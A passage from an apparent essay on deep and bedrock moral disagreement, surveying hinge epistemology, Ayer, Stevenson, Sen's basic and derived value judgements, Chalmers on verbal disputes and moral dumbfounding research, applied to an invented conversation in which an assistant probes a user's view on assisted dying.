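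Crispin Wright offers a third account in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), arguing that people can be *entitled* to accept a hinge without evidence that it is true. Someone who looks out of the window to check the weather trusts their eyes. They could have their eyes tested, but then they would have to trust the test. Since inquiry could never begin if people trusted nothing, they have a default right to trust some things as long as they have no reason to doubt those things. Two people who disagree might make progress by appealing to other hinges that both are entitled to trust. But if their ways of inquiring depend on different assumptions, each might be entitled to a hinge that the other rejects, and both could reasonably keep their views.

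### What a clash of hinges leaves unexplained

Ranalli (2018), in *What is Deep Disagreement?*, sets out what a theory of deep disagreement should explain. His main example is Henry, who believes that the Earth is no more than 6,000 years old, and his atheist neighbor Richard. They genuinely disagree, and both think they are giving reasons. Their disagreement persists and extends to many related questions.

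The idea that the two sides have different hinges explains well why their disagreement spreads. An argument about the age of a particular rock may really be about the age of the Earth. Ranalli calls this an *indirect* deep disagreement, because the parties argue about one claim but their positions commit them to disagreeing about a hinge. In a *direct* deep disagreement, they argue about the hinge itself.

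The other features are harder to explain. If reasons cannot count for or against hinges, Henry and Richard are wrong to think that they are giving reasons for their own, and the theory's defenders must explain why people so often make this mistake. Wright's account has a similar difficulty, because people in these disputes offer what they take to be evidence, and an entitlement isn't evidence. The theory could explain why the disagreement persists by saying that nothing could rationally resolve it. Ranalli replies that philosophers should argue for this conclusion rather than build it into the definition of deep disagreement.

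It may not even be clear that Henry and Richard disagree. Danièle Moyal-Sharrock holds that hinges are more like rules and neither true nor false. On that view, they may be following different rules, just as two people playing different card games do not disagree about which card is highest.

Ranalli does not claim to have refuted the hinge theory, and how serious each problem is depends on which account of hinges one accepts. The problem about reasons seems especially serious for moral disputes. People on both sides of the abortion debate publish books of arguments, and at least some of these arguments probably bear on what the two sides disagree about.

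### Killing as a basic moral certainty

Wittgenstein's examples in *On Certainty* are mostly about the physical world. Pleasants (2015), in *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, argues that there are moral certainties of the same kind. His main example is that killing an innocent person who threatens nobody is very wrong without some special justification or excuse. He says the same of inflicting pain without good reason.

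To test whether something is a basic certainty, Pleasants imagines someone stating, doubting or justifying it in ordinary life. If someone suddenly remarked that it is wrong to kill people, listeners would wonder why. He finds philosophers' explanations of the wrongness of killing equally strange. Don Marquis explained it by the loss of a valuable future, and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Franklin Miller by the victim's total and permanent disability. Pleasants accepts that killing has these effects, but he finds the explanations absurdly trivial compared with the act, and audiences tend to laugh when he reads them aloud.

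The laughter is weak evidence, because people also laugh when someone solemnly explains the obvious. The reason killing is wrong can also matter in disputed cases. Marquis used his explanation to argue that abortion is wrong, since a fetus too would lose a valuable future. The same explanation might count in favor of assisted dying when a patient has only a few days of pain left. People may be certain that killing is wrong and still need to know why before they can decide such cases.

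Pleasants also answers two objections from a 2013 paper by Stefan Rummens. One is that people can break moral norms but cannot defy physical certainties. A murderer can kill while believing that murder is wrong, but a person who knows that humans have no wings cannot jump out of a window and fly. Pleasants replies that the person can still jump and flap their arms, and will suffer the consequences. Moral certainty concerns what people should not do, so a murderer can still be certain that murder is wrong. This reply seems right, since people often do things they are sure are wrong.

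Rummens's other objection is that different societies have had incompatible moral certainties. Many accepted slavery, and Nazi Germany systematically killed huge numbers of innocent people. Robert Brice also objected that societies differ over who counts as innocent, or even as a person. Pleasants answers that every society is certain that killing is wrong, but that societies learn to allow different exceptions. He thinks that people in Nazi Germany came to see whole groups as dangerous and as less than persons, and so stopped applying the certainty to them. He mentions, as evidence that the certainty remained, that Heinrich Himmler and Adolf Eichmann reacted with visceral distress when they saw mass killings they believed were justified.

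Distress at a killing does not show that someone regards it as wrong, just as a medical student may faint at their first operation without thinking that surgery is wrong. Another problem with Pleasants's answer is that it makes the certainty universal by treating the disputed cases as questions about exceptions, and people give reasons for exceptions. He expects even pacifists to accept some kinds of killing, such as voluntary euthanasia for patients in chronic suffering. If so, the user in the assisted-dying exchange and a supporter of assisted dying can share the certainty and disagree about whether a dying patient's request justifies an exception.

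*Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties* (2019) uses two euthanasia cases to argue that people can meaningfully question both the wrongness of killing innocent people and the badness of death. These cases may also cast doubt on whether either is a basic moral certainty.

### Certainty without content

The philosopher Cora Diamond compares "slavery is unjust and insupportable" with "7 + 5 = 12" and thinks that in both cases there is nothing else to think. Deininger and Grimm (2024), in *Certainties and the Bedrock of Moral Reasoning*, disagree. They argue that people today can understand the arguments Americans gave for slavery in the 1830s, repugnant as they were, while a sincere denial that 7 + 5 = 12 makes no sense. They therefore call the claim about slavery "quasi-undoubtable", meaning that people could doubt it but should not.

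Deininger and Grimm reserve bedrock in the strictest sense for rules that have no particular moral content, such as the rule that equals should be treated equally. Under this rule, a parent cutting a birthday cake must give each child the same amount unless there is a reason not to. A parent who gives the birthday child a bigger slice is still following the rule if they regard that child as different because of the birthday. But the rule cannot settle who counts as an equal, which is much of what people argue about in disputes over the status of a fetus.

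Caprioglio Panizza makes the strongest case that moral disputes themselves involve hinges. She argues that, for the most committed people on each side of the abortion debate, the value of life or of bodily autonomy has all four of Pritchard's properties. Both sides usually accept both values but differ in the role each plays in their thinking. A person for whom the value of human life is a hinge will treat a pregnant woman's distress as no reason at all for abortion, rather than as a weak one. Each side then asks the other to accept something "unthinkable", a world that the other cannot see anyone rightly choosing.

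This plausibly describes some people, but probably fewer than the public debate suggests. Caprioglio Panizza herself warns that campaigners use the word "unthinkable" for effect, and that there is no test for the genuine cases. She also says that people have an ordinary moral disagreement when they disagree about how much weight to give two values and can look for a shared principle to weigh them. Many opponents of abortion would allow it to save the woman's life, which suggests they are weighing values against each other.

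### Three claims compared

Pritchard's four properties and Pleasants's test give different results for different moral claims.

"Torturing someone for fun is wrong" fits the description of a hinge commitment well. Hardly anyone doubts it, and people don't reach it by deliberating. They rarely say it, and saying it unprompted would seem odd. If someone offered a clever argument that torture for fun is acceptable, most listeners would conclude that the argument had a flaw, even if they couldn't find it. Deininger and Grimm could still object that we understand what denying the claim would mean. On Coliva's account, it would not be a hinge of rational inquiry either, since someone could learn about the world without it. At most, it might play a similar role in moral thinking.

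"A fetus is a person" fits the idea of a hinge commitment poorly. Some people are completely certain of it, but many others are unsure, and both supporters and opponents discuss it openly. Supporters also give reasons for it, which may include the continuous development from embryo to child or the presence of a soul from conception. A disagreement about the claim could still be deep in Ranalli's indirect sense if it came from different hinges about God, for example, but then the hinge would be the religious commitment. The claim is also partly about the word "person", which may mean a human organism, a being that can think, or one that has a right to life.

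"A life is not ours to end" is harder to classify. In the invented exchange, the user gave other reasons first and reached this principle only after several questions, so they may have held it without stating it. They were firm and offered nothing further in support. This is consistent with a hinge, but also with a principle the user learned in childhood and has never had to defend. The assistant does not know how the user applies the principle to cases such as self-defense or turning off a ventilator. If they accept some of these and can explain why, reasons affect how they understand the principle, and it looks less like a hinge. If they see no need to explain, that would be some evidence that it is one.

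### Hinges that people doubt

A claim can be a hinge for one person even though many others doubt it. Wittgenstein treated it as certain that nobody had ever been to the moon, and the first astronauts landed there in 1969. He expected certainties to change. He compared them to a riverbed, which shifts slowly as the water moves over it, and wrote that people may test a proposition at one time and use it as a rule for testing others at another. So a moral conviction that many people have given up may once have been a hinge for them, and may still be one for somebody else.

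Caprioglio Panizza says that a commitment is no longer a hinge once it is open to doubt. Some philosophers go further and hold that a claim is a hinge only while an inquiry takes it for granted. The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine points out that, on this view, a claim stops being a hinge as soon as people debate it, so they can never have a deep disagreement about it. An assistant that asked about a hinge would also stop it from being one. This view seems too strong, because people can answer questions about a conviction without becoming less certain of it.

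Still, public controversy makes it less likely that a claim is a hinge. Someone who has argued about abortion for years has heard the objections, has answers to them, and tries to give reasons for their own view. Exceptions are easiest to imagine among people from communities where nobody questions the claim. A user from such a community might first meet a serious challenge to it in a conversation with an assistant.

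The moral claims that look most like hinges are therefore the ones that users are least likely to dispute. An assistant will seldom have to persuade anyone that torture for fun is wrong. It will far more often discuss abortion and assisted dying, where people usually have reasons for their claims or disagree about exceptions to a principle they share. So the hinge model supports ending the argument in fewer cases than it first seems to. Even when a user's principle is a hinge, Pritchard's account gives the assistant a reason to stop challenging it directly, but not to stop discussing the beliefs around it.

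A disagreement over a hinge in Pritchard's sense may not be a bedrock moral disagreement. Such a hinge can change along with a person's other beliefs, so the user's principle could be a hinge and still be a derived value judgement, however certain they feel about it now. Someone may also hold a bedrock principle that isn't a hinge, one they state openly, argue for and sometimes doubt, but would keep whatever facts they learned.

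## Basic and derived value judgements

The idea that some moral principles would survive any change in a person's factual beliefs is older than the literature on deep disagreement. A. J. Ayer's *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) bases an account of moral argument on it. Ayer thought that moral judgements express feelings and state nothing that could be true or false. Someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" mentions the theft and expresses disapproval of it, much as they would by saying "You stole that money" in a tone of horror.

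One objection, which Ayer took from the philosopher G. E. Moore, is that people do dispute about values. If "thrift is a virtue" and "thrift is a vice" only express different feelings, the two speakers do not contradict each other. Ayer accepted that they do not, but replied that such disputes are always really about facts. On his account, one person tells another that they have mistaken somebody's motive, misjudged the effects of an action or overlooked special circumstances, and hopes that once the two agree about the facts, they will also feel the same way about the action.

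Ayer thought that agreeing on the facts usually settles a moral dispute, because most people argue with others who had a similar moral education. If both disapprove of every action of a certain type, one can get the other to disapprove of a particular action by showing that it belongs to that type. Ayer concluded that moral argument is possible only if the parties presuppose a shared system of values. When an opponent with a different moral "conditioning" accepts all the facts and still disagrees, people stop arguing, say that the opponent's moral sense is undeveloped, and finally resort to abuse.

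Ayer challenged doubters to invent an argument about values that does not come down to logic or fact. This is hard to do, partly because "logic" covers so much. When the assistant asked whether the user would still object if someone other than a doctor ended the patient's life, it was checking what the user's view implied, and Ayer could call that logic. But if logic includes such checks, people who share few values can still argue a good deal, since any one person's moral views may conflict with each other.

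Charles Stevenson developed a similar theory in the 1930s and 1940s. He distinguished disagreement in belief, where two beliefs cannot both be true, from disagreement in attitude, where two people want things they cannot both have. In one of his examples, John's mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, Yale apparently denied Stevenson tenure because he had concluded that some ethical disputes may be rationally irresolvable.

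Most moral disputes involve disagreement about both facts and aims. A union and a company arguing about wages may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and how much the company earns, and they also want different outcomes. Stevenson thought the moral issue would remain if they agreed on all these facts but still had different aims. He thought it would be over if they came to want the same thing, even if some of the facts were still in doubt.

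This helps an assistant see which part of a dispute would remain if the facts were settled. It does not show whether that part is bedrock, because attitudes often depend on beliefs. The union might drop its demand if it believed that higher wages would close the factory. For Stevenson, any factual statement that a speaker thinks likely to change attitudes also counts as a reason, so it is hard to tell good reasons from merely persuasive ones.

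### Supposing that the facts were different

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments* (1967), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen called a value judgement basic to a person if they would keep it however their factual beliefs changed, and "non-basic", or derived, if they would not. The same judgement can therefore be basic to one person and derived for another. Sen returned to the distinction in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970).

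Sen tests whether a judgement is basic or derived by asking the person to imagine different facts. Suppose someone says that a rise in national income means the economy is doing better. We can ask whether they would still say so if the poor had become poorer and the rich much richer. If not, the judgement is derived.

We can repeat the test on the judgement that a derived judgement rests on. Someone may think that a government should not let the money supply grow faster than output, because they believe that this causes inflation. If they gave up that belief, they could fall back on the judgement that governments should not cause inflation. That judgement may depend on further beliefs about what inflation does to people, and so on. Sen writes that one might hope to arrive at some basic judgements in the end.

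Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, thinks that Sen refuted Ayer, who wrote as if all value judgements were basic. This is a little unfair, since Ayer said that moral arguments are usually about facts. The more important difference between Ayer and Sen is that Ayer assumed people can tell when an opponent has acknowledged all the relevant facts and still disagrees, while Sen doubted that anyone can be sure of this.

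Sen made the point against another economist, Lionel Robbins, who had written that a disagreement about ends is "a case of thy blood or mine", or of live and let live if less is at stake. Robbins's example was whether it is moral to charge interest on a loan, a question he thought left no room for argument. Sen asked how Robbins could know that both sides' judgements were basic. One side might object to interest because they believe it traps poor borrowers, for example, and might stop objecting if they learned that it helped the borrowers.

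Sen concluded that "some value judgments are demonstrably non-basic, but no value judgment is demonstrably basic". Asking people whether a judgement is basic can't establish whether it is, because nobody has considered every way the facts could have been. Asking whether they would keep the judgement under particular factual suppositions works better, but it can only show that a judgement is derived. One supposition that changes a person's mind is enough to show this, while a judgement that stays the same under ten suppositions might still change under an eleventh.

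An assistant can never prove that a user's principle is basic, although it can become more confident by asking about the factual changes most likely to alter the user's view. Sen also concluded that a judgement can be shown not to be basic, but this is less certain in conversation, because users can only predict how they would respond to different facts, and they may predict wrongly. Someone might say they would accept assisted dying if good records showed that patients were not being pressured, then read such records and still object.

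Other reasons may also outweigh a basic judgement. Sen calls a judgement *compulsive* if it settles the choice whatever the opposing reasons, and *non-compulsive* if it settles the choice only when nothing counts against it. Someone who says that one coat is nicer than another may still buy the other because it is cheaper. Similarly, a user might think, whatever the facts, that ending a life is bad, and still think that mercy sometimes matters more. The discussion can therefore continue after a principle turns out to be basic, because the user may not have decided how much weight it carries.

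### Testing "a life is not ours to end"

In the assisted-dying exchange, the assistant removed the user's reasons one at a time until only the principle was left. The earlier reasons, such as the worry about pressure, may still have mattered, because someone who has several reasons for a judgement can keep it after losing any one of them. Even a view that depended entirely on facts could therefore have passed each of these tests. The assistant needs to remove these reasons together, by asking the user to suppose that no patient feels any pressure, that some are in pain that nobody can relieve, and that someone other than a doctor gives the drug. If the user still wants the law to forbid assisted dying, the principle is the only reason they have given that could explain this.

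The assistant then tests the principle itself. It asks whether the user would hold it if there were no God. The user says they haven't been to church in thirty years and it would be just as wrong. Next the assistant asks about a patient who refuses a ventilator. The user would allow that because the illness causes the death. They therefore restate the principle as a rule that nobody may deliberately cause a death, even their own.

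Someone who accepts killing in self-defence does not hold "never kill" as a basic judgement, but they may hold "never kill except in self-defence" as one. A user who adds this exception has made the principle more precise without changing their mind, though under Sen's test it can look like a change of mind. When a supposition produces an exception, the assistant should therefore ask the user to restate the principle, then test the new version.

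So far the assistant has chosen all the suppositions, and it may have missed the belief that matters most. It asks what the user thinks would be lost if people did end their lives this way. The user says that once people can choose when a life ends, everybody will start to wonder whether the sick are worth the trouble. This is a prediction, so the assistant asks the user to imagine that fifty years have passed and nobody values sick people any less. The user says that ending a life this way would still be wrong, but that they are no longer sure it should be a crime.

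The user's judgement about the law was therefore at least partly derived, even though none of the earlier suppositions had changed it. Nothing the assistant tried changed the user's moral principle, so it would be reasonable to treat that principle as basic for the rest of the conversation. The user and their sister could still look for evidence about how attitudes to sick people change where assisted dying is legal. They might end up supporting the same law but disagreeing about whether anyone should use it.

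Some suppositions are too strange to be worth making, such as that the dead come back to life after three days. The user might accept assisted dying if they did, which strictly speaking would make the principle derived, but nobody expects to find such evidence. A judgement is basic in Sen's strict sense only if the person would hold it whatever the facts were. A moral disagreement is bedrock if it would remain once both sides agreed about the actual facts, so it can be bedrock even if neither side's principle is basic. An assistant should ask mainly about beliefs that the user could really be wrong about.

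The AI should also consider the other person's reasons. The user's sister may think that a dying adult can choose when to die because she believes that people who ask for help to die rarely change their minds. If that belief is false, and she would give up her view on learning this, the disagreement is not bedrock, however firmly the user holds their own principle.

### Looking for a real case

Philosophers have tried to find out whether any actual moral disagreement would survive agreement on the facts. Richard Brandt looked for such a disagreement among the Hopi, a people of the American Southwest. Anthropologists had described many unfamiliar moral codes but seldom recorded how far the differences came from beliefs about religion or nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* recounts Brandt's 1954 report that Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to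 a string and played with them so roughly that few lived long. One informant told him that nobody objected.

Brandt then looked for a factual belief that could explain this. The Hopi he spoke to did not think that animals are unable to feel pain, or that animals who suffer are rewarded after death. He concluded that Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude". In effect, he had carried out Sen's test by interview thirteen years before Sen described it. His result has the same weakness, because he could rule out only the beliefs he thought to ask about.

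Michele Moody-Adams raised a different objection in 1997, arguing that actions and institutions have meanings peculiar to their culture, so two groups that seem to judge the same thing differently may not understand it as the same thing. An American reader who pictures a child tormenting a pet may be picturing something that no Hopi parent would recognize. Moody-Adams thought this makes it impossible to show that a moral disagreement between cultures could never be resolved. The *Moral Psychology* entry replies that careful observation and interviews can show what people mean. If they could not, it adds, those who believe that moral views would converge could not appeal to the evidence either.

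The reply seems fair for anthropology, where researchers can spend months with the people they study. The objection is a bigger problem for an assistant that has talked with a user for only ten minutes. The user may be thinking of the old woman who feels she is a burden, while a supporter is thinking of a man with a wasting disease who has wanted the same thing for two years. They could agree about every statistic and still be judging different cases.

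John Doris and Alexandra Plakias used the term "defusing explanations" for philosophers' attempts to explain a moral disagreement by some failing in the people or their circumstances. They argued that such explanations do not work for differences over violence between white northerners and southerners in the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had traced these differences to a southern "culture of honor," in which a man who is insulted must respond or lose his reputation. Nisbett and Cohen thought that settlers had brought this culture from herding regions of Britain, where herders who seemed weak were easy to rob.

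In one experiment, Nisbett and Cohen sent job enquiries to hundreds of employers in the name of a 27-year-old man with a criminal conviction. In some letters, the applicant had killed a man in a fight after the man told people in a bar that he was sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged the applicant to step outside. In others, the applicant had stolen a car when his family needed money. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killing but not to the theft. In another experiment, a man bumped into students in a corridor and swore at them. After the insult, cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85 percent in southern students and about 35 percent in northern ones.

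Doris and his co-authors of the *Moral Psychology* entry consider several defusing explanations:

- **Self-interest.** People may favor whatever benefits them. But the southern employers were excusing a stranger, and they would presumably excuse anyone else in his position.
- **Ignorance of the facts.** Northerners and southerners presumably agree about what happened in the bar and that the man's words were an insult. If southerners saw clearly how much violence the code of honor causes, they might abandon it, or they might think that honor is worth the price.
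- **Irrationality.** To make this charge stick, a critic would need evidence that southerners reason badly about other things as well. Otherwise the critic is just treating the disputed values as a symptom.

The second explanation also depends on separating the facts from the values, and "insult" makes that difficult. To call something an insult is partly to describe it and partly to say that it wrongs someone. Putnam argues that many moral words, such as "cruel" and "courageous", combine the two so closely that nobody can extract a purely factual part. "Pressure" may be another such word. If so, an assistant cannot always ask a user to change the facts while keeping the values fixed.

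The experiments show that the two groups respond differently, but not how they would respond if they agreed on the facts. Nobody asked the employers whether they would still sympathize if they learned, say, that such leniency leads to more killings. Doris and his co-authors imagine the answer, and admit that their conclusion is tentative. The hormone levels are even weaker evidence, because someone can be furious at an insult and still think that hitting back is wrong. Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser objected that northerners and southerners may both condemn such violence and differ only in how strongly.

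Fraser and Hauser preferred a study in the Mexican state of Chiapas by Linda Abarbanell and Hauser. Rural Mayan villagers did not judge it worse to cause a harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing, but Mayans in a nearby town and Western internet users did. This bears directly on assisted dying, since the user would allow a patient to refuse a ventilator but forbid a lethal drug. However, the study did not show that the difference would survive further reflection.

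That is the main reason all these cases remain only candidates. Some philosophers count a lack of systematic reflection as a failing, alongside ignorance and bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) says that philosophers have not agreed on a list of such failings, and that confident estimates of how much moral disagreement would survive ideal conditions may therefore be premature. An assistant has far less to go on than these researchers did, so its estimate should be at least as tentative.

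### Values are not axioms

Sen's method of working backwards can suggest that moral outlooks are structured like geometry, with everything else built on a few basic judgements. These would be like axioms, which nothing else in the system supports. The philosopher John Dewey denied throughout his career that a rational system of values needs any basic judgements. According to Putnam, Sen in effect went some way towards the same view by arguing that nobody could verify that a judgement is basic.

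Many philosophers think of moral reasoning as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, in which people revise their general principles, their judgements about particular cases, or both until they fit together. The user could allow patients to refuse ventilators because the principle permits it, or they could feel so sure about the ventilator that they change the principle. Working backwards through their reasons could lead in a circle, because they might justify the principle by mentioning the old woman who feels that she is a burden, then mention the principle to explain why her case matters so much.

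Björkholm quotes Fogelin's remark that deep disagreements come from "a whole system of mutually supporting propositions". That description fits this picture better than the axiom does. A principle in such a system may be very hard to give up because so much else would have to change with it. But it is still not a foundation, because other parts of the system help support it.

On this view, "bedrock" would describe the disagreement rather than any single belief. Two people might agree on all the relevant facts, each revise their views until those views fitted together, and still disagree about assisted dying. Their disagreement would be bedrock even if neither could name a principle from which the rest of their views followed. The definition of a bedrock moral disagreement allows for this because it refers only to facts, reasoning and meaning.

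It is still unclear what counts as an error in reasoning. If unnoticed conflicts between a person's own judgements are errors, hardly anyone has reasoned without error, and few disputes between ordinary people have reached bedrock. If only plain logical mistakes count, many more disputes have. The first reading seems better for an assistant, because pointing out a conflict gives the user something to think about. For example, a user might say that a patient can refuse a ventilator because it is her body and her decision. An assistant could ask why the decision is hers in that case but not when she asks for a lethal drug. This question introduces no new fact, so Sen's test would never have led to it. The user may have a good answer, for instance that refusing treatment is not the same as causing death. But if they do not, there is still room for argument even though no evidence would change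 their mind.

This doesn't make all moral judgements equally open to revision. Most people would sooner distrust a clever theory than accept that a child's pain doesn't matter. The coherence view can allow that a person should revise such judgements last.

### Disagreement and moral truth

A user who learns that a disagreement has reached bedrock may conclude that neither side is right. Ayer thought that moral judgements are neither true nor false, but he based this on a general theory of meaning that few philosophers now accept. J. L. Mackie gave a more direct argument from disagreement in 1977. He noted that moral codes vary between societies and periods, but admitted that this alone proves nothing, since scientists disagree too. He thought that scientists disagree because they have too little evidence, whereas people hold different moral views because they live differently. For example,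 he thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. Mackie found this more plausible than the idea that most societies perceive objective values but many perceive them very badly.

The *Moral Disagreement* entry points out a gap in this argument. People could pick up their views on marriage from the way they live whether or not there are moral truths about marriage. Mackie's explanation may show that we do not need moral truths to explain disagreement, but it does not show that there are none. To show that, he would need another premise, such as that people in good conditions would come to agree on moral truths if there were any.

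Moral realists, who think there are objective moral truths, can reply that the conditions have rarely been good, and use defusing explanations to account for most disagreements. Some point to questions on which people have come to agree, such as slavery. Realists can also accept that a few moral questions have no definite answer and insist that others do. They can also object that the argument would prove too much, because philosophers disagree persistently about free will and about whether numbers exist, and hardly anyone infers that there is no truth about these things. Enoch, in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, tentatively concludes that disagreement is a much smaller problem for realists than people often think.

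Disagreement may be a greater threat to moral knowledge than to moral truth. Sarah McGrath argued in 2008 that a person does not know a disputed moral claim if they have no more reason to think that their opponent is mistaken than to think that they themselves are. Björkholm doubts that this argument applies to deep disagreements, because each side usually thinks that the other is misinformed or reasons badly. The argument seems to apply more to bedrock moral disagreements, in which neither side has made a mistake of fact or logic. A realist can reply that one side recognizes a moral truth that the other fails to see, but must then explain what the ability to recognize such truths is and how anyone could tell who has it.

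If McGrath is right, the user and their sister should both be less sure of their views. That would not mean that both views are equally good or that there is nothing to be right about. An assistant that tells the user "there is no right answer here" is taking a side in a philosophical dispute, and nothing the user said about assisted dying supports that claim.

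## Disputes that only look like clashes of basic values

Sen's test asks whether someone would keep a judgement if the facts were different, but their answer can mislead. The two sides may be using a word differently. Someone may say they have no more reasons when they do, or call a rule absolute without having thought about exceptions. People may also be wrong about what their opponents value. Any of these can make a dispute sound like a clash of basic values before anyone has found out what it is about.

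### Taking away the word

In 1907, the philosopher William James described an argument about a squirrel on a tree. A man walks around the tree, but the squirrel moves too and always keeps the trunk between them. People disagreed about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James answered that it depends on what they mean by "go round". The man does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

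The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), starts from this case. He calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. The same sentence can be the subject of a verbal dispute between two people and a real one between two others, so nobody can classify a topic in advance. Asking for definitions often fails, because people can use a word well without being able to define it. Chalmers's *method of elimination* does without definitions:

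1. Both sides stop using the contested word and its close synonyms.
2. They look for a claim in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If they find one, they can argue about that instead. If they don't, the dispute was probably verbal.

Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But if they disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they may have nothing left to dispute without the word "planet", except how astronomers should use it.

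The user in the assisted-dying exchange would let a patient refuse a ventilator, because the illness then causes the death. Suppose their sister replies that a doctor who switches off a ventilator is killing the patient, and the user insists that this isn't killing. If they stop using the terms "killing" and "taking a life", they can still agree that the doctor switches off the machine because the patient asked, that the patient dies of the illness a few hours later, and that the doctor did nothing wrong. Their dispute about the ventilator was therefore verbal.

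The method gives a different result for a lethal drug. The user says a doctor who gives one is killing the patient, and the sister says it isn't killing if the patient wants to die. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label. Killing₁ could mean deliberately causing a death, and killing₂ could mean deliberately causing the death of someone who wants to live. Both can then agree that the doctor commits killing₁ but not killing₂. They still disagree about whether a doctor may deliberately cause the death of a patient who asks for it, so only part of their dispute was verbal.

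Dropping the word "killing" also clarifies why the sister mentioned the ventilator. She wanted to argue that anyone who accepts one kind of killing should accept the other. Without the word, her argument is that it makes no moral difference whether the illness or the drug causes the death. The user can give reasons against that, whereas repeating "yes it is" and "no it isn't" would have settled nothing. An assistant can prompt this by asking, "Can you tell me what is wrong with it without calling it killing?"

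Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, writes that if a philosophical dispute is merely verbal, the right response is to declare it over. Outside philosophy, that can be too quick. Chalmers points out that the meaning of "murder" matters a great deal when a court applies a law, and that words such as "torture" affect how people see an act even after someone has distinguished their senses. "Killing" probably has a similar effect. The sister may know exactly what the doctor does and still object to a word that makes him sound like a criminal. An assistant that told her the dispute was only about words would overlook that objection.

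The method can also expose a false agreement. The user and the sister might both say that everyone deserves to die with dignity. But the user may mean that nurses should wash and comfort patients and treat them with respect until they die, while the sister may mean that patients should be able to choose when they die.

### When no other words are left

Chalmers's method sometimes misses a real dispute. Suppose a Kantian thinks an act is right if it conforms to certain duties, and a consequentialist thinks it is right if it has the best results. If they drop the word "right", they can still disagree about what people ought to do. If they also drop "ought" and every other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement, since they might agree on every nonmoral fact about the act.

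Chalmers thinks their dispute probably isn't verbal, even though the usual rule would classify it that way. He thinks they have no other words left for stating their disagreement. He calls this a *bedrock dispute*, meaning a substantive dispute that people cannot restate as a disagreement in more basic terms. A *bedrock concept* is one that gives rise to such disputes.

Chalmers lists certain moral uses of "ought" among his candidates for bedrock concepts, along with consciousness and existence, but he says that any such diagnosis is tentative. Some philosophers would choose "right" or "good" instead, or specific virtues and vices. Some subjectivists would say that no moral concept is bedrock. They think that two people who agree on the nonmoral facts and still argue about right and wrong are having a verbal dispute, because the answer depends on whose preferences they mean. Others accept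 that moral words as a group are indispensable but deny that any one is more basic than the rest. Chalmers has no conclusive argument against this last view, but he finds it natural to think that "ought" is more basic than "murder", since asking what the killer ought to have done helps clarify a dispute about murder, while the reverse helps much less.

He also warns that people can rarely claim to have reached bedrock. If two people agree on everything about an object except whether to call it a car, they shouldn't say that "car" is a bedrock concept.

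The user and the sister were left disagreeing about whether a doctor *may* deliberately cause a patient's death. "May" belongs to the same family as "ought", so the method probably can't take them any further. This shows that their dispute is real, but not that it is a bedrock moral disagreement. Chalmers's bedrock consists of concepts, and he explicitly distinguishes it from claims that nobody can argue for. Two people can mean exactly the same thing by "ought" and still have plenty of evidence to exchange about what a doctor ought to do.

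Chalmers's method cannot by itself distinguish a verbal dispute from one in which the two sides have no other words left for what they disagree about. He suggests asking what depends on the answer. If the user and the sister would support the same laws and make the same bedside choices whichever of them was right about the word, their dispute is probably verbal.

### Running out of stated reasons

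The user ended by saying that a life simply isn't ours to end. Many participants in a well-known experiment said something similar about a different act. *Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) describes interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. The students heard a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once while on holiday in France. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer.

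An interviewer then argued against whatever reasons the students gave for disapproving. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer could point out that Julie and Mark had used contraception. The share of students who said that what the two did was OK rose from 20 percent at the start to 32 percent by the end. Jonathan Haidt wrote in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that many people eventually say something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." The researchers called this *moral dumbfounding*, which they defined as keeping a moral judgement, stubbornly and with puzzlement, without supporting reasons.

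Haidt took the result as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards. If so, a user who says "it simply isn't" may be reporting a strong feeling with no principle behind it. In that case, an assistant that treated the remark as a basic value would be attributing to the user a principle they don't hold.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students had reasons but had just stopped mentioning them. The researchers first asked 24 students to rate parts of the story from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. These students mostly believed that Julie and Mark would keep the secret, with an average rating of 83. They gave only 25 to the claim that the relationship would not suffer, and 20 to the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

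In a second study, the researchers interviewed 28 other students in much the same way, but gave them a list of possible reasons. Of the 21 who disapproved, none changed their mind after the interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. The average number of listed reasons they endorsed fell from 2.0 to 0.3, and 15 of them said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. By the usual signs, these students were dumbfounded, but all 21 also said they could not believe the story would have no bad consequences.

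When the researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of the students, all of them agreed that they should not have withdrawn their reasons about harm. Most said they had felt pressured or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed. Ten students had also said that incest is wrong in itself. Seven of these later said they had no strong reason, even though the interviewer's point about harm did not address that reason.

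The third study was designed to count people who really had no reasons. Out of 53 students, 14 believed that the siblings' act was harmless and also thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 still disapproved. In interviews, one changed her verdict and another gave up the principle about harm. A third explained that he had only been reporting what most people think, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

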